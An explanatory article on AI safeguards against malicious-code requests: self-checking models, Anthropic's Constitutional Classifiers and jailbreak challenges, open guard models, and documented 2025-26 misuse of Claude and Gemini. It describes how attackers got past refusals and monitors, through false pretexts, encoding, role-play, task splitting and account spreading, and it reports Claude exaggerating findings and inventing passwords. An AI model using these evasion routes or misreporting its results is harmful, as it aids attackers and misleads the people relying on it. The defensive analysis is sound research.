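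The full-size model, PurpCode-32B, gave safe answers to 98.2% of the red-team requests for help with attacks, compared with 96.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 91.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The result is more impressive because university teams had written those requests to break a smaller PurpCode model. But PurpCode-32B resisted attacks spread over several turns only 87.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest it did worse on these because their reinforcement learning used only single-turn requests. PurpCode-32B also answered fewer of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, 92.7% compared with 96.1% for Sonnet 4.

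### When each design would notice a problem

Suppose a company forbids its programs from displaying employees' home addresses. Someone asks a model for a staff directory with "contact details", and the model writes a 600-line program. The first 399 lines load and sort the records, line 400 adds the home address to the page, and the remaining lines arrange the layout.

| Design | Earliest point at which it could notice | What would follow |
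|---|---|---|
| Second pass | After line 600 | The software withholds the whole program, unless the user already has it |
| Full reset | Around line 400 | The model discards everything and starts again |
| Stepping back | Around line 400 | The model rewrites only the part with the address |
| Deliberative alignment | Before line 1 | The model leaves out addresses, or asks what the user needs |
| PurpCode | Before line 1 | The same, with reasoning trained on rules about code |

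The last two designs act earliest and save the most work, but they depend on the model inferring in advance that "contact details" might include addresses. If it doesn't, it can write all 600 lines without another check. PurpCode's code analyser wouldn't help, because it runs only during training. A developer could combine reasoning at the start with a second pass at the end, but this would require compute for both.

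Malicious code can be hard for a model to catch when it reviews its own output, because a single line of the code seldom plainly breaks a rule.

### Shared blind spots

The best argument for self-checks is that a model reviewing its own work can use the conversation, the files it has opened and its own reasoning about what the user is trying to do. In an example OpenAI published, a user encoded a request to disguise it. The o1 model decoded the request, identified the attempt to trick it, and refused. A simple filter that checked only the text as written could have missed the attempt.

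The main objection to self-review is that the same network writes and reviews the code. If training never covered some kind of malicious code, the model may write it and then approve it. The attacker has also chosen much of the text that the model reads during review. A convincing story about an authorised test can mislead the model both when it decides to write the code and when it checks it.

Phute's small experiment offers a clue about how strong the overlap is. Each model missed one of its own 50 harmful answers but caught all 50 of the other's, including the one the other had missed. Two missed answers are too few to settle the matter, and Llama 2 caught all of GPT-3.5's answers partly because it flagged so much. Judging text is also a different task from writing it. Models that attackers had just induced to write harmful text recognised 98% of it on a second reading, which counts against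 the strongest version of the objection.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) provides better evidence of a shared weakness. Six smaller models trained on reasoning from seven stronger ones kept unsafe behaviour from before the training. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, its internal state tended to be closer to that of the model before this training. The unsafe answers usually still contained reasoning, so a safety analysis did not guarantee a safe result.

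The trained models were also inconsistent. For many of the requests on which a model had failed, more than half of eight new answers were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang tested ways for the model to choose among eight answers. Selecting the answer in which the model was most confident increased attack success by 46% to 87%, depending on the test. Selecting the answer least like the original model's behaviour reduced attack success by 28% to 35%, but it required eight answers for every request and lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by 7.6% and 11.4%. The experiments used general harmful requests and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a leading coding model is unknown.

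Models are poor at predicting their own behavior. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that even capable models struggled to predict whether they would refuse a request, and larger models were not consistently better. Asking a model how it would behave is therefore no substitute for testing the safeguard. The result is weaker evidence about a model's ability to review its own output, because reviewing existing text is easier than predicting behavior.

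Training raises a similar problem. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the method uses a model to judge outputs inside its own training loop, so an early mistake can become entrenched. Test cases and code analysers partly avoid this problem for code, because their results don't depend on a language model's judgement. PurpCode used both, but neither can determine whether a program is malicious, so the team used a language model for that. The team also used the same grading instructions in training and in the final tests, so a gap in those instructions would not have lowered the score.

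### Separate training, and the case for more reasoning

A second check helps less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the first. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of malicious requests and a second check misses 20% of all malicious requests. If the errors are unrelated, 2% get past both. If the second check misses everything the model missed, 10% get through, the same as without it.

OpenAI tries to keep its safeguards from making the same errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its model to handle dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers and offline checks, "to decorrelate our safeguards". OpenAI makes no such statement about cyber requests, although GPT-5.6 has separate monitoring for both. A separate reasoning model makes the monitoring verdicts, so the monitoring benefits from reasoning without the model that wrote the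 output having to judge it.

The monitor often seems to miss the same cases whether it reads the prompt or the answer. On OpenAI's test set of difficult cyber cases, its recall was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on the model's answers and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer, reading both added less than one percentage point to reading the answer alone, while unrelated errors would have produced a figure of about 95%. Some overlap is expected, because the same monitor reads both texts and some cases would be hard for anyone. Separate training can reduce shared gaps in knowledge, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as whether the user owns the computer under test.

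Supporters of reasoning models reply that a model makes fewer mistakes in checking when it has more time to reason. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two early OpenAI reasoning models more computing time while attackers tried to make them break rules. On many tasks the attackers' success rate fell towards zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. This is an advantage over refusal training, which requires developers to anticipate the kinds of request attackers will make.

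The result held mainly for unambiguous rules, such as giving the correct answer to a sum despite planted instructions to do otherwise. On requests for harmful help, attackers often found wordings that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy, and more reasoning did not prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law: extra time helps the judge apply a clear law but doesn't make a vague one clearer. A ban on ransomware is fairly clear, but a rule about exploits for systems the user is authorised to test depends on facts the model can't see, so extra reasoning is likely to help least with dual-use code.

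*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) presents evidence that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, so it complements safety training but does not replace it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that smaller open models benefit too, but that longer reasoning made models less robust when the reasoning steps were exposed. A developer that relies on a self-check therefore has a reason to hide the raw reasoning from users.

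Mowshowitz accepts that deliberative alignment works well against ordinary misuse, but points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's 2024 tests came from a time when models didn't reason about rules. Attackers were likely to adapt. OpenAI has since tested newer models against attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation, including some whose attacks it had kept out of training.

### GPT-6 Astra's adjustable boundary

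OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. Part of that gap may come from the choice of attacks. According to the Astra system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models. The improvement probably still extends beyond the attacks Astra was trained on, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra also improved against adaptive attackers over several turns.

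The same request can come from a defender or a criminal, and reasoning can't solve that problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model's judgement can thus draw on evidence from outside the conversation, which an attacker can't change by rewording a request.

The quality of that evidence then matters as much as the model's reasoning. The GPT-5.6 system card lists repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale among the patterns that can count against an account, but professional defenders do both. A new account, meanwhile, may have no history to flag. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and offers verified access to defenders whose legitimate work its systems might otherwise block.

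## Separate classifiers trained from written rules, 2025

In a self-check, the model that wrote the code also judges it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separately trained systems that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who published the method in January 2025, had first tried to train harmful behaviour out of the model, using attacks that had already succeeded. They turned to classifiers because that training did not generalise reliably, for instance from text to code.

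These classifiers were built and tested as safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the results measures how well the method stops malicious code.

### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules that sort content into harmful and harmless categories. The one the team published concerns chemical weapons. Its harmful categories include producing the most tightly controlled chemicals and evading export controls, while its harmless ones include explaining common medications and the chemistry of baking.

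The researchers turned the list into training data using a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote requests in every category and then answered them, and another model removed any refusals. Software produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team added harmless material collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations, and fine-tuned language models on all of it. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain without waiting for people to gather and label conversations.

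Adding examples generated from the harmless rules improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, because a classifier that has learned to give ordinary chemistry a low score can run at a stricter setting without wrongly refusing more requests. Developers choose that setting based on how many harmless requests they are willing to block.

Classifiers built on a model with no safety training did best, probably because safety training already teaches a model what counts as harmful, and such a model may treat any discussion of explosives as forbidden. The same problem would probably arise with code, where a model trained to treat anything related to hacking as suspect would be a poor starting point for a classifier that has to let penetration testers work.

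### Halting an answer partway

The input classifier reads the request inside a template that includes a question about whether the request is harmful. It also blocks attempts to agree on a cipher or other private code with the model, because the output classifier reads only the answer and could not interpret one written in such a code.

The output classifier produces a new score with every token of the answer. Its decision rule is short:

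p(k) = estimated probability that the complete answer is harmful, given its first k tokens

Halt at the first k for which p(k) > τ

Here τ is the threshold, and lowering it halts more answers. To set the thresholds, the team tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrong refusals. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrong refusals on ordinary conversations of several turns.

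A single high score is enough to stop an answer, so a longer answer gives the classifier more chances to stop harmless text by mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a later paper on streaming checks, uses the same rule to score several other tools, counting an example as unsafe if the check triggers at any point. As a made-up example, if each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of triggering a halt, the classifier would wrongly stop 0.2% of 200-token replies and about 2% of 2,000-token programs. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the real increase would be smaller, but a false-positive rate measured on chat may still understate the rate for code.

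Sharma and colleagues designed the training around this rule. At first they scored the classifier on its estimate at each token separately, which keeps training stable, then gradually switched to scoring it on the highest estimate so far. A brief false alarm in the middle of a harmless answer therefore counts against the classifier for the rest of that answer, just as it would in use, where a decision to stop is final.

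During training, every opening portion of a harmful answer gets the same label as the whole answer, even if the first sentences are harmless, so the classifier learns to predict harm before it appears. This seems to have worked for chemistry. In a check of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, a language model judged the text released before the classifier stopped the answer to be harmful in only 117 cases.

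The software that stops a flagged answer can fail too. In one early test, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. If the answer were code, that might be a dozen lines. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to this error.

### The prototype and the paid attackers

For the first test, Anthropic recruited human attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all of them. Anthropic told them how the defence was built. After a first submission, it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more.

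Software graded each answer by comparing it with what the unguarded model would have written, and an answer passed if it had at least half the detail. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. The team estimated the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

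However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Refusing that many requests makes attacks much easier to block, but no company could sell such a system. The result shows that a classifier can resist skilled attackers for a long time if its developer ignores how many ordinary requests it refuses.

Many of the better scores also came from weaknesses in the automatic grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was close to harmless, and others drew out answers that matched the grading list only because they were so long. Sharma and colleagues argue that such answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

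The team later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different set-ups. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary, safety-trained Claude. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is probably low because the participants had reworded their prompts so much. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary refusal training did little against people trying to get past it.

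### From 86% to 4.4%

The team then built a version that was practical for a company to run. It used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers, added many more rules describing harmless content, set new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. To test it, the team used software to generate 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining known techniques, including some aimed at classifiers. Of these prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and Anthropic reports that 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. No single technique worked on all ten test questions.

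This is a large improvement, and part of the test used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. But the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a person would change them after a refusal.

| Cost of the improved version | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% |
| Extra refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations | 0.38 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Extra refusals on 1,000 everyday chemistry conversations | 3.4 percentage points |
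| Wrong blocks on a standard test of chemistry knowledge | 1.50% |
| Wrong blocks on expert-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |

A full-size Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the classifier without special training, used more computing, refused more and caught less than the trained classifiers. The computing figure is an estimate based on average traffic, with about 19,300 tokens per request and about 600 per answer, and it assumes the classifier reads each answer once. The figure would be different for a coding service with a different mix of request and answer lengths.

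The refusal rates matter more for code. The 0.38 points are an average over users, most of whom never mention chemistry, and experts were refused far more often. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the classifier's limited ability to interpret technical material. They found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness.

### The public challenge of February 2025

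From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get past eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, and together they had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent about 3,700 hours.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer and adjust the jailbreak for some questions. The successful approaches included encoded text, role-play and harmless stand-ins for dangerous words. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

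Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the gaps. Both points are fair, but a few thousand hours of public effort succeeded where a similar amount of effort against the prototype had failed. A real attacker also would not have reported the result.

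The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target itself. He was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's reply is in effect a calculation. Sharma and colleagues imagine a weapon that takes many steps to make, with every step having to succeed. A full answer gives the attacker a 95% chance at each step and a half-detailed one gives 50%. If the classifiers let through full answers 60% of the time and half-detailed ones the rest of the time, the average chance per step is

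0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If each of 50 steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 77% per step, it falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million. Partial leaks therefore hardly matter if the process is long and the attacker cannot recover from errors. The team calls this calculation an illustration and concedes that real attackers can ask follow-up questions.

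### What carries over to code

The same method can be used outside chemistry. A developer can write rules that separate ransomware from backup tools, generate examples of both, and train classifiers on them. The streaming rule works on any text, and rules describing what is harmless should be even more useful for code than for chemistry, because so much harmless programming work resembles an attack.

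The trained classifiers themselves cannot be reused to block malicious code. The published constitution lists creating ransomware, viruses and botnets as harmless, so a classifier trained on those rules learns to let malware through. The team did this to teach the classifiers to ignore everything except chemical weapons.

Anthropic's argument about long processes is also weaker for code. With the same invented odds, a five-step task would still succeed 27% of the time, compared with 77% without the classifiers. Attackers can also recover more easily, because they can usually run a program to find out whether it works. Running it serves the same purpose as the grader that made the public challenge unrealistic for chemistry. Willison's objection is therefore stronger for malicious code than for nerve agents.

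Malicious code is also harder to predict from the first few lines. An answer about making a weapon tends to reveal its subject early, but ransomware and a backup tool can begin the same way. When they do, a classifier trained to predict the label of the whole program can do little better than guess based on how common malware was in its training data.

The rule against private codes would also cause problems in programming. A request for an encoded answer is suspicious in a chat about chemistry, but programmers often ask for encoded text, and many ordinary programs encode, compress or encrypt data.

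The 2025 output classifier read the answer without the request, a gap that Cunningham and colleagues addressed in the second generation. Still, no wording of the rules can establish whether the user is authorised. If expert chemists saw a quarter of their questions blocked, security researchers could expect something similar, since nearly all of their work is close to what the rules prohibit. Nobody tested this in 2025. Sharma and colleagues also note that their evaluation covered a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves agents out.

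### Guard models that anyone can run

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, but other companies have released tools that anyone can download. They read different things and act at different moments.

| Tool | What it reads | When it acts | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | A request, or an answer together with its request | Once the message is complete | F1 of 75.9 on requests and 67.5 on answers |
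| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B version (Alibaba) | The request, then each token of the answer | While the answer is being written | F1 of 89.1 on requests and 81.8 on answers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (OpenAI) | A written policy and the text to judge | When called, often after a faster filter | All labels correct in 46.3% of cases |
| CodeShield (Meta) | Program code | Before the code is accepted | 96% precision and 79% recall on insecure code |

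Precision is the share of a tool's flags that are correct, and F1 combines it with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 scores in the table are averages over English-language tests of harmful content in general, and none measures performance on malicious code alone. They can't be compared with the other two rows.

For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) had Meta's own experts label 13,997 requests and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model on three-quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. The model takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation as input, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories involved. During training, the researchers sometimes removed a category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the listed categories. Users can therefore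 substitute other rules without retraining. The original six categories included violence and self-harm. None mentioned computers, though a catch-all for planning crimes might cover computer crime.

Later versions of Llama Guard fill that gap. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists hacking, spyware and malware under non-violent crimes for Llama Guard 4, and has a separate category for abuse of code interpreters. But a category name is too brief to settle whether, for example, a test exploit counts as hacking, so the model's classification depends on its training data.

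The streaming version of Qwen3Guard adds two small layers to a language model, one that scores the request and another that scores each token of the answer. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the extra layers are needed because an ordinary guard model could check an unfinished answer only by rereading it from the start. For a 2,000-token program checked every 32 tokens, that would mean reading about 64,000 tokens in total, while the streaming version reads each token once.

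Its training differs from Anthropic's. To find where an answer turned harmful, the team cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it. The harmful part began at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and a judge also considered the text so far unsafe. Because everything before that point counted as safe, the classifier learns to detect harm already in the text, whereas Anthropic's learns to predict it. For a program with an innocent opening, detection should cause fewer false alarms but lets the opening through.

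Qwen3Guard flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as harmful, so that one odd token doesn't stop the answer. In 86.0% of 813 test answers, the first flag fell within the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one. When the text also included a model's reasoning, the tool found the harm within 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time. Both tests used prose, which has sentences to mark, whereas harm in a program may depend on two functions hundreds of lines apart.

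Qwen3Guard can also label content "controversial" and let the user decide whether to block it, which suits dual-use requests. Its scores depend heavily on how harm is defined. Treating controversial cases as safe raised the 4B version's F1 from 73.0 to 81.7 on one set of requests but lowered it from 85.9 to 75.5 on another. The averages in the table use the better setting for each test. Llama Guard had only one setting, so part of the gap between the two comes from this scoring method. The Qwen Team classes hacking as a non-violent illegal act, along with drug production and theft, and warns that determined attackers may get past the tool.

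**gpt-oss-safeguard.** In October 2025, OpenAI released a model that takes written rules as input each time it is used, whereas Anthropic's rules shape the training data and the finished classifier isn't given them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how a developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model reasons about them and returns a verdict with its explanation. The developer can change the policy just by editing it. For example, a security company could permit exploit code for its own test machines and forbid it for anything else, but the model would still have only the text to judge by.

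The low score of 46.3% comes from a strict test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every label was right. On the same test, GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version of the tool, scored 52.2%. On an older test of general moderation, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 was 82.9.

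OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computing power. Internally, OpenAI runs faster classifiers before Safety Reasoner, which sometimes finishes its check after the user has begun to receive the answer. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without additional cybersecurity data, so how well it identifies malicious code depends on the underlying model's earlier training and on how well the developer writes the policy.

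### CodeShield and the limits of looking for flaws

LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in April 2025, mainly protects AI agents from being turned against their own users. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three components, which Meta uses in its own products. PromptGuard 2 scans incoming text, including web pages, for jailbreaks. Agent Alignment Checks, which the team calls experimental, examines the agent's reasoning for signs that somebody has changed its goal. CodeShield scans the code that the agent writes.

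CodeShield is the only tool in the table built specifically for programs. It mainly uses static analysis, which searches code for known patterns without running it. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), it covers seven programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness, and its first layer responds within 60 milliseconds. To measure its accuracy, the researchers labelled 50 pieces of AI-written code per language by hand. Nearly all of its warnings were correct, but it missed about one in five insecure pieces.

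Those figures concern insecure code. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent that copies a database query from a popular web page. CodeShield rejects the change because the query inserts a visitor's text without checking it. The agent then rewrites the query until it passes.

The same check can catch a backdoor that relies on a familiar flaw, and Meta lists it as one layer of defence against code that an attacker has tricked an agent into adding. It offers little protection against a user who asks for malware. Ransomware can encrypt files with a sound encryption library and contain no weakness for CodeShield to find. If it did contain one, the agent would fix the flaw and try again, which would make the ransomware better.

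## Misuse in 2025 and the blocks built for cyber requests

By 2025, developers could study real attacks as well as test requests to learn how their safeguards failed. Anthropic and Google published accounts of criminals and state-backed groups misusing their models. Both companies could describe only the misuse they had found, so their accounts show how attackers got past the checks but not how often.

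Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned networks, collected passwords, disguised malware so that antivirus software would miss it, and drafted ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal had written in Claude Code's file of standing instructions that the operation was security testing under official support contracts, so every request came with this innocent explanation.

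A second case involved a British ransomware seller with little technical skill, who advertised on criminal forums from at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200 for a package. Anthropic judges that this person could not have written the encryption or the evasion code without Claude. In the 2024 RedCode tests, AI-written malware had looked far behind human-written malware. Within a year, this person was selling ransomware that Anthropic calls capable, though the company reports no victims.

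Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

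The group relied mostly on open-source tools that penetration testers use, and wrote little malware of its own, so a classifier looking for malicious code would have found little in much of the campaign. Claude's mistakes did more to slow the group down. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Google's model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini refused, but it gave useful information after the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which players practise breaking into systems. The group later used the same excuse for other work. An Iranian group that had also met refusals posed as students and as writers of academic papers.

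Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's data on 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and people who write malware may be easier or harder to catch than other attackers.

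### How the developers noticed

Anthropic's two 2025 reports explain how it found five of the operations.

| Operation | What gave it away | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Investigators' own searches for threats | Theft that may have affected at least 17 organisations |
| Chinese group attacking Vietnamese infrastructure | Investigators' own searches for threats | Nine months of activity, with apparent break-ins at telecoms companies and government databases |
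| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, an automated tool that analyses how people use Claude | Samples had appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing the code |
| Chinese espionage campaign | Sustained activity, which triggered detection | Break-ins at a handful of about 30 targets |
| North Korean malware group | Automated checks on new accounts | Nothing, because the group had not yet sent a request |

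None of these discoveries came from a check that judged and blocked a single answer, which suggests that the attackers who got through had learned to make each exchange look acceptable. Such checks may still be useful, because an attacker whose requests the model refuses may give up and never appear in a report.

Only the North Korean case ended before any harm. Anthropic immediately banned two of the group's four accounts, and the group abandoned the others. The check relied on internet addresses and domains that security companies had already linked to the group, so it would have missed a new group whose addresses had no such record.

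A developer that hosts its model can also see evidence that an attacker would prefer to hide. The Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the attackers' wider campaign, and also disabled their accounts.

Both companies then changed their safeguards. Anthropic began work on a classifier for the kind of extortion it had seen and added ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware. After the espionage campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks early. Google strengthened its classifiers and the Gemini model. These changes should help against similar attacks, but the companies made them after someone had already found the gaps.

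### Why false pretexts and split tasks work

A false pretext works because many honest people give the same explanation. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the Chinese group's questions would have been harmless if real contestants had asked them. A model that refused everyone who mentioned a contest would turn away students, and attackers would switch to another excuse.

In Google's case, someone asked about a compromised system, was refused, and only then mentioned a contest. The timing of the excuse was more revealing than the excuse itself. To detect this change of story, a check has to read the whole conversation, not just the latest request and its answer. If the attacker starts a new conversation after the refusal, no check limited to a single conversation can detect the change.

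Splitting an attack into separate requests removes evidence of its purpose. Requests to test whether a password works, list the services on a network or sort the contents of a database may each be routine. They amount to an attack when they all target the same victim without consent. In the espionage campaign, the attackers' software kept track of the overall plan and gave each copy of Claude only its part. An exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its request, would still have examined one harmless-looking part at a time.

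Some arithmetic shows why a developer might look at the whole account. To use invented figures, suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary programmer. If each request counts as separate evidence, then after n such requests

odds that the user is an attacker = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ

After one request, the probability is about 0.02%, far too low to justify a block. It reaches about 9% after ten requests and 99% after twenty. A programmer who asks one networking question will probably ask another, so real requests are not independent evidence. Certainty would therefore build more slowly, but twenty weak signals can still add up to strong evidence.

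By the same arithmetic, attackers can avoid detection in two ways. They can spread the twenty requests over ten accounts, so that each account reaches only about 0.04%. They can also behave like professional penetration testers, who send much the same requests, so that the factor of 2 falls towards 1. A longer record may therefore never distinguish an intruder from a tester, though it can distinguish one from a web developer.

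### Open models, resellers and stolen keys

Attackers can also avoid the developer's checks by running an open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can download, on their own computers. The developer then can't run a streaming check or ban an account. Only the model's refusal training remains, and a small amount of retraining can remove most of it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that in 2025 APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware against Ukraine that generated commands with an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while it ran. The commands collected documents and information about the victim's computer. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, probably with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could have cut off that access, but nobody could have done so if the group had run the model on its own server.

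How much protection attackers can escape this way depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. The evaluators compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both then no more than about two months old.

In testing, Kimi performed competitively on structured security tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of two restricted models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

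By November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency linked the lower cost of these attacks to widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks direct AI agents through an attack, and their developers originally meant them for authorised testing.

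The agency also gave reasons not to overstate the danger. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and ordinary security practices would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also easy to detect for now because they generate a lot of suspicious activity.

Resellers are a different problem from open models because a reseller's customers still use the developer's own model, with its refusals and classifiers. But they avoid the account check, because the developer doesn't know who they are. Stolen keys to an API, the connection through which other software uses a model, have the same effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. In an account check, their requests would have appeared to come from a real business with an innocent history.

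Safeguards on closed models matter most while those models can do things that open ones cannot. The cases of malicious cyber activity that Anthropic investigated up to August 2026 all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available only since June, and Anthropic could count only the activity it detected.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

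On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, with new safeguards against cyber misuse. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities that require extra protection. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities.

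OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the model's High rating a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. The model passed all three of the company's warning tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the simulations lacked active defenders, and the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company.

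The new safeguards included OpenAI's two-tier monitor, in which a fast classifier passes security-related conversations to a reasoning model. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of such content, and anything it misses never reaches the reasoning model.

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. The model caught 77.8% of the risky requests and 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 37.1% of the requests it flagged and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. For every 100 risky answers in the test, it caught about 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 others. Live traffic contains easier cases but also far fewer risky ones, so the model's accuracy there could be better or worse.

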